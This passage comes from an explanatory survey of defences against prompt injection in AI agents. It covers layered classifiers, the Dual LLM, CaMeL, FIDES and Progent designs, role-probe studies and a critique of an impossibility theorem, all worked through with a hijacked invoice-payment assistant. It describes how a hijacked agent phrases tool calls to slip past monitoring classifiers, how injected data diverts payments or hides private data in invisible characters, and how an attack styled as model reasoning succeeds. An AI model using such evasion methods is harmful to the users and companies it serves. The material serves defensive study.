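If the first check also misses every attack that the second misses, 2% get through, 25 times the 0.08% expected if their errors were independent. In a less extreme case, 90% of attacks are clumsy and both checks catch them all, while the other 10% are skilful. The first check misses 40% of the skilful attacks and the second misses 20%, so their overall miss rates are still 4% and 2%. Even if the checks err independently on each skilful attack, 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8% of all attacks succeed, ten times the 0.08% estimate. If an attacker sends only skilful attacks, 8% succeed.

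Anthropic's design removes one source of shared errors, because the two checks read different text. But an attacker can influence both texts. The agent writes its tool calls after reading the hostile page, so a hijacked agent can phrase its request to look like part of the user's task. Anthropic admits that an injection which takes over the agent may get past the second check too. Delegation gives attackers another route, because a helper agent receives the main agent's order in place of the user's message, so whatever the order asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the main agent delegates work.

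In the published tests, a probe's effect varied with the model and the task, so there is no single miss rate to multiply by those of other layers. With probes on, successful attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.8 (with extended reasoning) fell by 70% in coding tasks but only by 28% when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. They fell by about 9% for Claude Mythos 5, which already resisted most of the coding attacks. Google's results show that combined defences can also do better than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. On its hardest calendar test, attacks succeeded 94.6% of the time against the trained Gemini 2.5 and 10.8% of the time against the older model with a warning in the prompt. If training and the warning worked independently, about 10% of attacks would succeed against the two together, but the measured rate was 6.2%.

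Anthropic's best evidence is for the two checks together. In its browser tests, about 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with neither check, and one succeeded with both. The pair stopped nearly everything that had worked against the model, whether or not the checks fail independently. However, the attackers had refined their texts by interacting with the model, and someone who refined them against the two checks might do better.

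Shared errors are most likely when an attack looks like a normal part of the task, as it can with the invoice assistant. The user writes "pay this week's invoices", and the agent requests a payment of €1,840 to some account. The classifier's input doesn't include the invoice, so it can't distinguish an honest payment from a diverted one. The probe's input includes the invoice, but an account number is expected there. Willison gives a similar example from programming, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a tool that secretly steals data. The step looks like normal preparation for the task, and he doubts that any version of Anthropic's checks could stop it.

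One remedy is to give the classifier more facts from sources the attacker doesn't control. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier, Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or private. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A classifier that checks payments could similarly be given the paying company's register of supplier accounts.

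### What the developers concede

None of these companies claims to have eliminated prompt injection. OpenAI wrote on 22 December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Shi and colleagues say adversarial training is not enough by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote that a 1% attack success rate is still a meaningful risk. OpenAI added in March 2026 that filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

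Supporters of this view say a low and falling rate of successful attacks is enough for most uses if the company also monitors the agent and limits what it can do. In ChatGPT, for example, separate software tries to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, and either shows the user exactly what would be sent or blocks it. OpenAI also advises people to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it narrow tasks instead of wide discretion over their email.

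The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility to users. People can learn to recognise a scam, but only OpenAI can repair its agent. This objection is only partly fair. The advice about logins and narrow tasks puts some of the work on users, but OpenAI also retrains the agent whenever it finds a new class of attack. The article's more serious point is that an unsolved flaw makes agents hard to justify for banking or confidential documents.

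Whether a given failure rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used. As a rough calculation, suppose the invoice assistant receives 1,000 hostile invoices a year, each for €1,840. If 0.08% succeed, the expected loss is about €1,500 a year. If the checks tend to miss the same invoices and 0.8% succeed, the loss is about €15,000, which a large company could still accept as a cost of automation. But if the assistant can pay any amount and each hostile invoice asks for €2 million, even the 0.08% rate gives an expected loss of €1.6 million, so a payment limit would reduce the expected loss far more than a tenfold improvement in the filters.

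The comparison with fraud detection holds best where losses are small and reversible, and where one successful attack doesn't lead to many others. Summarising public web pages, sorting email and drafting replies for a person to send usually meet these conditions. Much programming does too, if the agent works on a copy and somebody reviews the result. A low average rate of successful attacks is much less reassuring when a single one is unacceptable. Nobody can recall a leaked medical file or trade secret, and a large transfer to a criminal's account may be impossible to recover within minutes. A single success is also unacceptable when an agent can delete a company's live database, or when a guard model's approval is the database's only protection.

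Anthropic similarly doesn't offer its two checks as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommended such review in August 2026, when it made the checks the default. This recommendation is in some tension with its own experiment, in which most human testers let a dangerous command through. Part of the explanation may be how often people have to decide. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of the permission requests that interrupt their work but 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Someone who approves a few large payments a week may pay closer attention than someone facing their fiftieth request of the day.

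## The view that ordinary code around the model should do the enforcing

Supporters of a third view want as much of a system's security as possible to rest on ordinary code, such as a payment limit, which the wording of a hostile invoice cannot affect. They assume that an attacker can make the model produce any output, and they limit what those outputs can do.

### The case for assuming that the model can be fooled

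*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to one in image recognition, where researchers have known for over a decade that tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and still have no reliable fix. A language model that resists every hostile text looks at least as hard to build, but a system can be secure even if the model inside it is not. The paper's guiding principle is stricter than anything developers of filters promise: once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

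Ordinary code can enforce such a principle because an agent affects the outside world through its tool calls. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that defended Gemini, point out in *Progent* that a tool call has a name and typed arguments, whereas the model's reasoning is free text. A program that checks whether an account number is on a list takes a few lines, but nobody knows how to write a short program that recognises every manipulative email. The account check can also meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor.

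Earlier flaws of the same family were also contained this way. Narisetty and colleagues add cross-site scripting to the examples of SQL injection and buffer overflows. In cross-site scripting, someone posts text to a website and other visitors' browsers run it as code. Websites contained the problem with two measures that don't involve detecting the attack. They encode users' text so that browsers display it instead of running it, and they tell browsers which places code may come from.

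A rule enforced in code, such as a list of approved accounts, also stays the same when the vendor replaces the model or an attacker finds a phrase that the model's training never covered. The rule catches accidental errors too. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, note that a model can misread the user or make a needless tool call when nobody is attacking it, and that the consequences can be similar to those of an attack.

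Training and filters are still useful under this view, because a model that rarely follows an attacker's instructions is rarely blocked by the rules and so finishes more of its work. But the company doesn't depend on training or filters to prevent the worst outcomes.

### The privilege-drop rule and Biba's integrity levels

Under the privilege-drop rule that David C recommends, a model that reads a party's text keeps only that party's privileges, which would leave the invoice assistant unable to pay anything. But the rule restricts individual models, so a system can use one model to read the email and another to make the payment. The first model can then lose its privileges without preventing the payment. This is called privilege separation, and its success depends on what the first model can pass to the second.

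The rule has a close ancestor. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, Ken Biba gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level, which records how far others can rely on it. Young, in *Foundations of Computer Security*, a lecture at the University of Texas, names the three policies that Biba built on these levels:

- Under strict integrity, a program may not read data below its own level or write to anything above it.
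- Under the low-water-mark policy, a program may read low-level data, but its own level then drops to match.
- Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its level. The policy restricts only what it writes.

An ordinary agent in effect follows the ring policy. It can still use every tool after reading a stranger's email, which is safe only if it handles bad data well. The privilege-drop rule is the low-water-mark policy, which lowers an assistant's integrity level when it reads less trusted data. A payment changes the company's bank account, which has high integrity, so an assistant whose level has dropped may not make one.

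Young says only strict integrity had much lasting influence. The oldest of the agent designs below resembles it, because the model that can pay never reads the email. Narisetty and colleagues also interpret these designs through Biba's rules, but they add one legitimate way for data to move up a level, endorsement through a trusted channel. For example, the finance director might confirm a new supplier's account number.

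### Dual LLM

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools, stores their results and passes messages between the models.

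Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs an instruction to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. The controller does this without showing the email to the privileged model, which then outputs an instruction to summarize `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the output as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller replaces the name with the summary on the user's screen. The privileged model never receives any of the email's text, so nothing in the email can change its plan.

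The summary needs the same treatment as the email, because a hijacked model can copy the attacker's instruction into its output. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

The controller also has to limit what reaches the user's screen. A link can carry private data in its address and send it when the user clicks, while an image can send data in the same way as soon as it loads. Willison would therefore let an assistant show only links and images that point to approved sites. Even then, an attacker who controls the text of a summary could use it to trick the user into copying private text to the attacker's website. A user could also paste hostile text into a request, where the privileged model would treat it as trusted input.

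Willison called this proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap, using an example that Willison (2025) retells in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different address, and the privileged model, which can't see the address, has the document sent there.

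Programmers distinguish a program's control flow, the order of its steps, from its data flow, the values that pass between the steps. Dual LLM protects the control flow, but the attacks on Bob's document and the invoice assistant change only the data. In the invoice attack, the privileged model plans to read the invoice, extract the amount and the account, and pay. The quarantined model returns the attacker's account, and the controller sends €1,840 to it. Dual LLM would prevent the invoice from adding a second payment or deleting the inbox, but not the theft.

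### CaMeL and the invoice, line by line

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, closes this gap by tracking the data as well. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, a language that models already write well. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. When the program computes one value from another, the interpreter carries these records over to the new value. Before each tool call, it checks the records against a policy.

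The designers call these records capabilities. The term comes from the same tradition as Hardy's remedy for the Tymshare compiler. Hardy's capabilities, however, were permissions that a program held, while CaMeL's are tags on data.

Suppose the finance director asks the assistant to pay the printing firm's latest invoice. Modelled on the example in Willison's post, the program might be:

```
1  invoice = find_email("printing firm", "invoice")
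2  amount  = ask_quarantined("Total due?", invoice, type=Money)
3  account = ask_quarantined("Account to pay?", invoice, type=AccountNumber)
4  pay(amount, account)
```

The company has a policy for each tool:

```
find_email:  always allow
pay:         allow if account came from the user or the supplier register
             and amount is at most €5,000;
             otherwise ask the user
```

The invoice contains the hostile sentence, and the quarantined model obeys it.

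| Line | Value | Label | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `invoice`: the full text, with the hostile sentence | From an outside email | Runs the search, which the policy always allows |
| 2 | `amount`: €1,840 | From an outside email, through `invoice` | Runs the quarantined model, which has no tools |
| 3 | `account`: the attacker's account | From an outside email, through `invoice` | Runs the quarantined model again |
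| 4 | Payment of €1,840 to the attacker | The labels of `amount` and `account` | Finds that the account came from an email, stops and asks the user |

The attack fools a model at line 3. The declared type ensures only that the result has the form of an account number, and the attacker's number has that form. At line 4, the interpreter stops the payment without judging whether the invoice looks suspicious.

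It would have stopped an honest invoice too, because the printing firm's real account number would have come from the same email. The label records a value's source, which is no guide to whether the value is right. For a known supplier, the program should take the account from somewhere better:

```
3  account = supplier_register("printing firm")
```

The name in this line comes from the director's request and the register belongs to the company, so the interpreter treats the account as trusted and makes the payment. The hostile sentence is still in the invoice, but no step uses the invoice to choose an account. The invoice still determines the amount, so a dishonest printing firm could overcharge, up to the €5,000 limit. A new supplier would not be in the register, so somebody would have to confirm its account, for example by telephone.

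The policy needs as much care as the tracking. If the director had asked for all of this week's invoices to be paid, the program would have had to take each supplier's name from the invoice. The account would then depend on untrusted text, even though the register can return only accounts that the company has approved. A policy that allowed only values free of outside influence would block all these payments, so the company would need a rule that accepts whatever the register returns. An attacker could then choose which approved supplier was paid but could not add a new one.

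Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and he liked that it didn't add more AI to achieve them. CaMeL can also improve privacy. Extracting a number is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the privileged model then receives the request but not the emails.

### FIDES and labels that combine

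FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also labels data, but it keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model chooses one tool call at a time. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a secrecy label, public (L) or secret (H). When the system combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. With ⊔ as the sign for combining,

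(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

A text that draws on a confidential price list and a stranger's email is therefore both secret and untrusted.

The labels can also be sets of people. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a text that combines the two. An integrity label can be the set of people who could have written a text, and this set grows when documents are combined. If the same two groups can edit the two documents, any of the four people could have written part of the combined text.

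FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. Its integrity rule allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the call's label is trusted. Its secrecy rule allows a call to send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The secrecy rule limits what an injection can leak but doesn't prevent the injection.

In its tests, the paper uses a looser combination for tools such as email. The agent may send secret data to an outsider if it made that decision in a trusted context, because the user presumably intended it.

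A model's answer can depend on anything in its context, so the system gives the answer the combined label of the whole context. In a simple agent, one untrusted email makes every later tool call untrusted. This is Biba's low-water-mark policy again, and it would leave the invoice assistant unable to pay.

FIDES keeps the context's label from dropping by using variables, an idea borrowed from Dual LLM. Before a tool's result reaches the planning model, the system compares the label of each part with the context's label and hides any part that would lower it. Dual LLM hides the whole result, whereas FIDES can hide the body of an email but leave the mail server's timestamp visible, which gives the planning model more information. The planning model can also have a quarantined model answer questions about a variable, or read the variable directly and accept the lower label.

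For the invoice, the planning model requests the payment without having read the email, so the request itself is trusted. The account number comes out of a variable, however, and is still labelled untrusted. The outcome depends on which of these labels the policy covers:

| Policy for the payment tool | Diverted payment | Honest invoice, account from the email | Honest invoice, account from the register |
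|---|---|---|---|
| The request must be trusted | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| The request and every argument must be trusted | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, because the amount comes from the invoice |
| The request and the account must be trusted | Stopped | Stopped | Paid |

Costa and colleagues set out the policy that covers every argument as their general rule for consequential actions. For the money-transfer tool in their tests, they used the weaker policy that covers only the request. That policy would let the diverted payment through, although FIDES would have the label needed to stop it. The policy that suits this company covers the request and the account. The paper describes the same arrangement for a messaging tool, where the recipient must be trusted but the message may draw on a web search.

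### Progent and rules on each call

Progent checks each tool call against a set of rules, without using labels. A rule allows or forbids one tool, and may set conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum, a list of values or a text pattern. The program checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. Blocking by default is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The rules are meant to apply their principle of least privilege to a single task, so that the agent can make only the calls the task requires.

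In a simplified version of Progent's notation, a company could write these rules for the invoice assistant:

```
forbid  pay  when  not (account in [A1, A2, A3])
forbid  pay  when  5000 < amount
allow   pay
```

A1, A2 and A3 are the accounts of the company's approved suppliers. When the hijacked assistant requests a payment to the attacker's account, Progent applies the rule about accounts and returns an error message instead of paying. The agent can then try to finish the user's task another way. The company could also have Progent end the task or ask the user what to do.

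Progent allows payment of an honest invoice from a known supplier even if the account number came from the email, because the number is on the list. A CaMeL policy that depends on the number's source would block that payment. But Progent doesn't record where a number came from. Suppose account A2, which is also on the list, belongs to a dishonest stationer who gets a false instruction into the printing firm's invoice. Progent would allow the payment to the stationer, whereas the CaMeL policy would block it because the account number came from an email.

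Narisetty and colleagues want a check that can be added to an existing agent, as Progent can, but that also uses the origin of each argument. They are unsure whether this is possible, because software with access only to the tool calls and their results cannot trace how the model turned untrusted text into an argument.

Least privilege also requires different rules for different tasks. An agent needs the tool for sending email if it has to email Alice, but not if it only summarises the inbox. Progent therefore has a language model draft the rules from the user's request, before any untrusted text arrives, and revise them as the agent gathers more information. Revising the rules brings back the risk of prompt injection, since a hostile email could cause the model to add a permission.

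Progent handles the danger with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that they allow nothing the old rules did not. Any other change needs approval. The solver searches for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. Because the rules are formulas, it can cover every possible argument at once, which testing could never do for the model's response to every possible email.

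Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The rule-writing model then proposes letting the agent read email, look up the account and post to Slack. This expands what the agent may do, so somebody has to approve it. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name, and the change takes effect at once.

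One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt. If the same email had caused the rule-writing model to add a rule allowing email to be sent, the solver would have detected that the rule expanded the agent's powers, and the approver could have refused it.

Progent therefore guarantees that the agent gains no new powers without approval, but not that its powers are safe. The initial rules may already be too generous, and an approver may accept the wrong request. A company can set Progent to reject every expansion automatically, but the agent will then fail at tasks like Alice's. The company can also write permanent rules that override the model's.

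If a permanent rule in Progent forbids payments to unknown accounts, no rule the model writes can permit them. But if the permanent rules only allow payments to known accounts, a payment to an unknown account matches none of them, so Progent checks the model's rules, which might allow it.

Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permitted calls. Shi and colleagues give the example of text that leads an agent to favour the attacker's product among several valid options. If the user has authorised a hotel booking, the checker treats it the same way whichever hotel the agent picks.

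### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They look instead for agents that can do a limited range of tasks while resisting injections. Their six patterns for such agents include Dual LLM and one in which the agent writes a program, for which they cite CaMeL.

| Pattern | What it permits | What it gives up |
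|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model translates a request into one or more actions from a fixed list | The model never sees the results, and developers have to foresee every action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text, and can then use the results in later calls | The plan can't adapt to what the agent finds, and hostile text can still change the content of a call |
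| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which code or another model combines with the rest | The models can't compare documents, and a hostile document can still falsify its own answer |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model directs a quarantined one through variables | The planner can't respond to the text itself, and a variable may hold a false value |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a full program that calls tools and quarantined models | The program has to anticipate every case, and hostile text can still change values unless something checks them |
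| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query, then lets the model word the answer | The answer can't reflect the rest of the message, and hostile text in the query's results can still have an effect |

Unlike the others, context minimisation treats the user as a possible attacker. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to trick it into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search for current offers. The system then deletes the customer's message, so the trick is gone by the time the model writes its reply.

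The choice of design pattern changes what an attacker can do to an assistant that tidies files. In one example, the user wants all tax-related PDFs in one folder, and one of the files contains malicious instructions. If the model can run any command, those instructions can make it do anything the user could do. Asking the user to confirm each command helps little, since most people can't judge whether a command is safe. The action-selector pattern is safe because the model never reads the files, but that also prevents it from recognising which ones concern tax.

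Plan-then-execute might limit the model to the commands for finding and moving files, but a hijacked model could still use those commands to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. With map-reduce, one model reads each file and answers only whether it concerns tax. Ordinary code, or a model that never sees the contents, then moves the files. The text in a hostile file can cause that file to be moved to the wrong folder, but it can't affect any other file.

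The paper also applies map-reduce to an agent that finds this month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and answers yes or no, and another model sends the files that received a yes. An attacker who plants instructions in a file can at most get that file sent as an invoice, which they could also have done by writing a fake invoice. The design protects the search for invoices, but it doesn't protect their payment, where the contents of a fake invoice cause the harm.

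Dual LLM has a different weakness when the quarantined model has access to private data. Suppose a stranger emails to ask for information and the user tells the assistant to reply. The quarantined model needs the stranger's message and the user's recent emails to draft an answer, so an instruction in the message can make it hide private details in the draft as invisible characters. The privileged model has no access to the draft, and a user who reviews it may not notice the hidden text.

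FIDES's secrecy rule would stop this reply, because the draft carries the labels of the private emails and the stranger is not permitted to read them. But the looser combination of rules the paper used for email would allow it, because the decision to reply came from the user.

### Tasks in which the text determines the next step

All of these designs work best when the agent can decide its steps before it reads anything untrusted. Costa and colleagues formalize this by calling a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain, provided that values can pass through variables. Paying one named supplier's invoice qualifies, since the assistant always finds the email, extracts the amount, looks up the account and pays.

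A task such as paying an invoice only if it is not marked as a duplicate does not qualify, because the planner's choice between paying and stopping depends on the invoice's text. FIDES can handle this task by having the quarantined model return a yes or a no, which a policy can allow to pass to the planner because it carries so little information. A hostile invoice can cause the wrong answer, but that answer can only select between two actions already in the plan.

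When a user tells an agent to "do what this email asks", the planner can decide almost nothing in advance. Wang and colleagues warn that designs which separate control from data may severely reduce an agent's usefulness in complex tasks. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for the approach, and say that the current answer is to have the user endorse each action. That again relies on a human reviewer, who gets tired and whom an attacker can also try to deceive.

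Several banking tasks in the tests of FIDES required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a transfer. Opening the file made the context untrusted, so FIDES refused the transfer. Costa and colleagues count these refusals as intended behaviour, because an attacker could have written the file. The user would have to schedule the transfer by hand.

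## Is the mixing of instructions and data inherent in the model?

Systems that put ordinary code around a model can't do some tasks, because they are built on the assumption that the model may obey anything it reads. Much of this restriction would be unnecessary if the model could reliably tell instructions from data. Schneier and David C doubt that current model designs allow this, mainly because a prompt is a single stream of tokens. Other researchers have measured how much models confuse instructions with data, tried to prove that they always will, and redesigned models to keep the two separate.

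### How well current models separate the two

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a test called SEP, which Zverev had introduced earlier with a different group. It consists of 9,160 pairs, each with an instruction and some data to apply it to. The tester adds a probe, which is an unrelated instruction that produces a telltale word if the model follows it. The model receives each pair twice, once with the probe among its instructions and once with the probe in the data. It scores well if it follows the probe in the first case but not in the second. The first case matters because a model that ignored every probe would never obey an injection but would also fail to follow its user.

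None of the models in Zverev's first study reliably separated instructions from data, and neither better prompts nor extra training solved the problem. The study's score is an average over harmless probes that nobody has optimised, so it measures a model's typical behaviour rather than its behaviour against an attacker.

Models also confuse the user's own words with pasted text when nobody has planted an instruction. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on 300 editing tasks. In each task, the user asks for an edit, pastes a text and then types a casual remark on the next line. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text. When editing a technical question, one model turned the remark "I barely slept last night" into a statement in the question about a sleepless night. Llama-3.1-8B made this kind of error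 least often, in 7.7% of cases, and OLMo-2-32B most often, in 66.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 made it in 19.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 32.0%.

An extra blank line before the remark did not significantly help any model. Markers around the pasted text cut the error rate to 2.0% for Opus and 11.7% for Sol, and an added instruction to leave out everything outside the markers cut both to zero. Without markers, the model has to infer from the wording where the pasted text ends, so these errors are not failures to follow instructions. They suggest that models classify a sentence partly by whether it fits its surroundings. When the remark suited the pasted text, such as a code comment after code, Opus treated it as part of that text 56% of the time, although those remarks also differed in meaning from the casual ones.

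### Role probes

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* examines the same weakness inside the model. A model processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to predict from those numbers whether a token belonged to the system, the user, a tool, the model's reasoning or its answer. Because the training passages were identical under all five role tags, the classifier could only learn the differences that the tags made to the numbers.

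The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, run through the open model gpt-oss-20b. The average probability the probe assigned to the model's reasoning being reasoning was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation under the user's tag. In that last case, the probe assigned only a 2% probability to the same text coming from the user, so the way the text sounded outweighed its tag.

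The result held across four models and 200 real conversations. The probes still classified user-written text as user text when it was placed under the tool tag, with average probabilities between 76% and 88%, while the probability for "tool" never exceeded 20%. The same applies to an order hidden in an invoice, which arrives as a tool result but reads like a request from the user. Similarly, text looked less like a system prompt to the probes the later it appeared, and inserting system tags further on made no difference.

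To connect this with actual attacks, the paper tested an agent that summarised web pages containing a command to send out a secret file. The command stayed the same, while the text introducing it varied across 212 templates. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored the command as most like user text. The paper's own attack, which imitates the style of a model's private reasoning, succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% when another model had reworded the same arguments to remove that style.

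An introduction that makes a command look like the user's could also make it more persuasive in some other way, so the rise from 2% to 70% does not establish the cause by itself. But the relationship held even among introductions that all attributed the command to the user. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

The paper's method supports the conclusion that tags change the model's internal state less than style does, which is weaker than the paper's own conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. The tags must have some effect, because a probe could not learn from them if they left no trace. Zverev and colleagues found something similar in a Llama model with the standard architecture. After several layers, a simple classifier could reliably tell instruction tokens from data tokens, even on prompts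 chosen to defeat shortcuts. The model therefore has information about the source of a text, but nothing guarantees that this information will affect its output.

### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training cannot stop a language model from mixing instructions and data. They describe the model as two steps. First, a table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and the same token always gets the same vector, whoever wrote it. Then a calculation turns the sequence of vectors into probabilities for the model's possible actions, some of which are control decisions, such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory.

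The input consists of trusted text s followed by untrusted text u. Let C(s, u) be the probabilities of the control decisions. The model has a property called Semantic-Faithful Control if, for every s,

C(s, u) = C(s, u′) whenever u and u′ mean the same thing.

Decisions may depend on what an untrusted text means but not on how its author encodes it. For example, adding a string of meaningless characters to the end of an invoice must not change the probability of a payment.

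The proof starts with an observer who sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose that a vector can take only three values:

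| | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted text | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Untrusted text | 10% | 20% | 70% |

The total variation distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0 + 0.6) = 0.6, so the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 20%. The observer does best by guessing "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for C, and B doesn't help. Some overlap is certain among the vectors at the input, because "pay" has the same vector in the developer's prompt and in the invoice. Pant and colleagues found that between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also occur in users' messages, depending on the tokenizer. They assume that the overlap remains in the later layers, where each vector also reflects the surrounding text.

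Next comes attention. At the position where the model makes its decision, attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, and this sum splits in two:

result = Σ (weight × value) over trusted tokens + Σ (weight × value) over untrusted tokens.

A model that uses the invoice at all must give some of the invoice's tokens a weight above zero, so the invoice enters the calculation that produces the decision.

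Finally, a message can take endless forms without changing its meaning, through paraphrase, translation, unusual encodings or meaningless additions. Training covers only a finite number of these forms, and correct behaviour on those does not logically imply correct behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared calculation can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control.

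### Where the proof falls short

That conclusion is about guarantees and is much weaker than a claim that every model fails. In the final step of the proof, however, Pant and colleagues infer that the equation fails for two equivalent texts because a defence cannot guarantee that it will treat them equally. This does not follow, because a network trained on a finite number of examples may also treat all other texts correctly, even if the examples cannot prove it.

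A model that never calls a tool, never refuses and never writes to memory is a trivial counterexample to the stronger claim, because it makes the same control decisions for every input and therefore for equivalent inputs. Pant and colleagues could reply that such a model has no decision for untrusted text to influence. They would find it harder to exclude a model that reads the invoice to summarise it but bases every payment on the user's request. The invoice has a weight above zero but doesn't change the decision. One of the paper's assumptions would rule this model out, but Pant and colleagues state that their main theorem does not need that assumption.

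To support the assumed overlap in later layers, they measured the distance (maximum mean discrepancy) between Llama 3.1 8B's vectors for system prompts and its vectors for users' messages. The distance was 0.61 at the input, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31, which they interpret as a partial separation that the model does not maintain. But this measurement cannot establish overlap, because two sets of vectors can lie close together without sharing any points. The two sets of text also differed in topic and style, not just in source.

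Pant and colleagues' treatment of role tags is also weak. They consider the tags forgeable because an attacker can include them in a message, which is true if the software turns a typed tag into the real token. In later chat models, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the provider's software inserts the tags and users no longer control them. If whoever wrote an invoice cannot produce the token that ends a tool's result, the position of that token determines exactly which text came from the invoice, and a few lines of code could work it out. The input then contains the information about source that a single vector may lack, but nothing in the model enforces its use.

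Semantic-Faithful Control is also different from resistance to prompt injection. It allows decisions to depend on the meaning of untrusted text, so an assistant that obeyed every order in every invoice, however worded, would satisfy it. An assistant that never paid an attacker would violate it if a stray character changed its probability of refusing a request from 1.0% to 1.1%. The paper nevertheless presents the impossibility of preventing prompt injection as a direct corollary of its theorem.

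Pant and colleagues also tried five known attack techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The attacks changed the length and phrasing of the replies, but both models refused every time. Their paper cites better evidence from earlier work, in which adding meaningless strings to the end of a harmful request turned refusals into compliance on several models. Those models did violate the property, but that finding is about particular models and doesn't depend on the theorem. The soundest part of the proof is finite coverage, which is essentially the limit Anderson saw in his tiger teams' work.

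### Proofs about filters

Two other groups have proved limits on filters. Both studied users who jailbreak a model to get forbidden information, but parts of their arguments also apply to prompt injection.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, begin with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. A filter therefore cannot recognise every harmful program that a model might write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and that attackers may never find the cases a filter gets wrong.

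Their second argument applies to outputs of limited length. Suppose the model can encode its answers in any reversible code the user describes. A filter based on meaning must then also block the coded form of a forbidden text, because the user can decode it. But for any forbidden text x and any permitted text y, there is a code that turns x into y. Unless the filter can identify the user's code, it must block y as well. Since y could be any permitted text, the filter must either permit everything or block everything.

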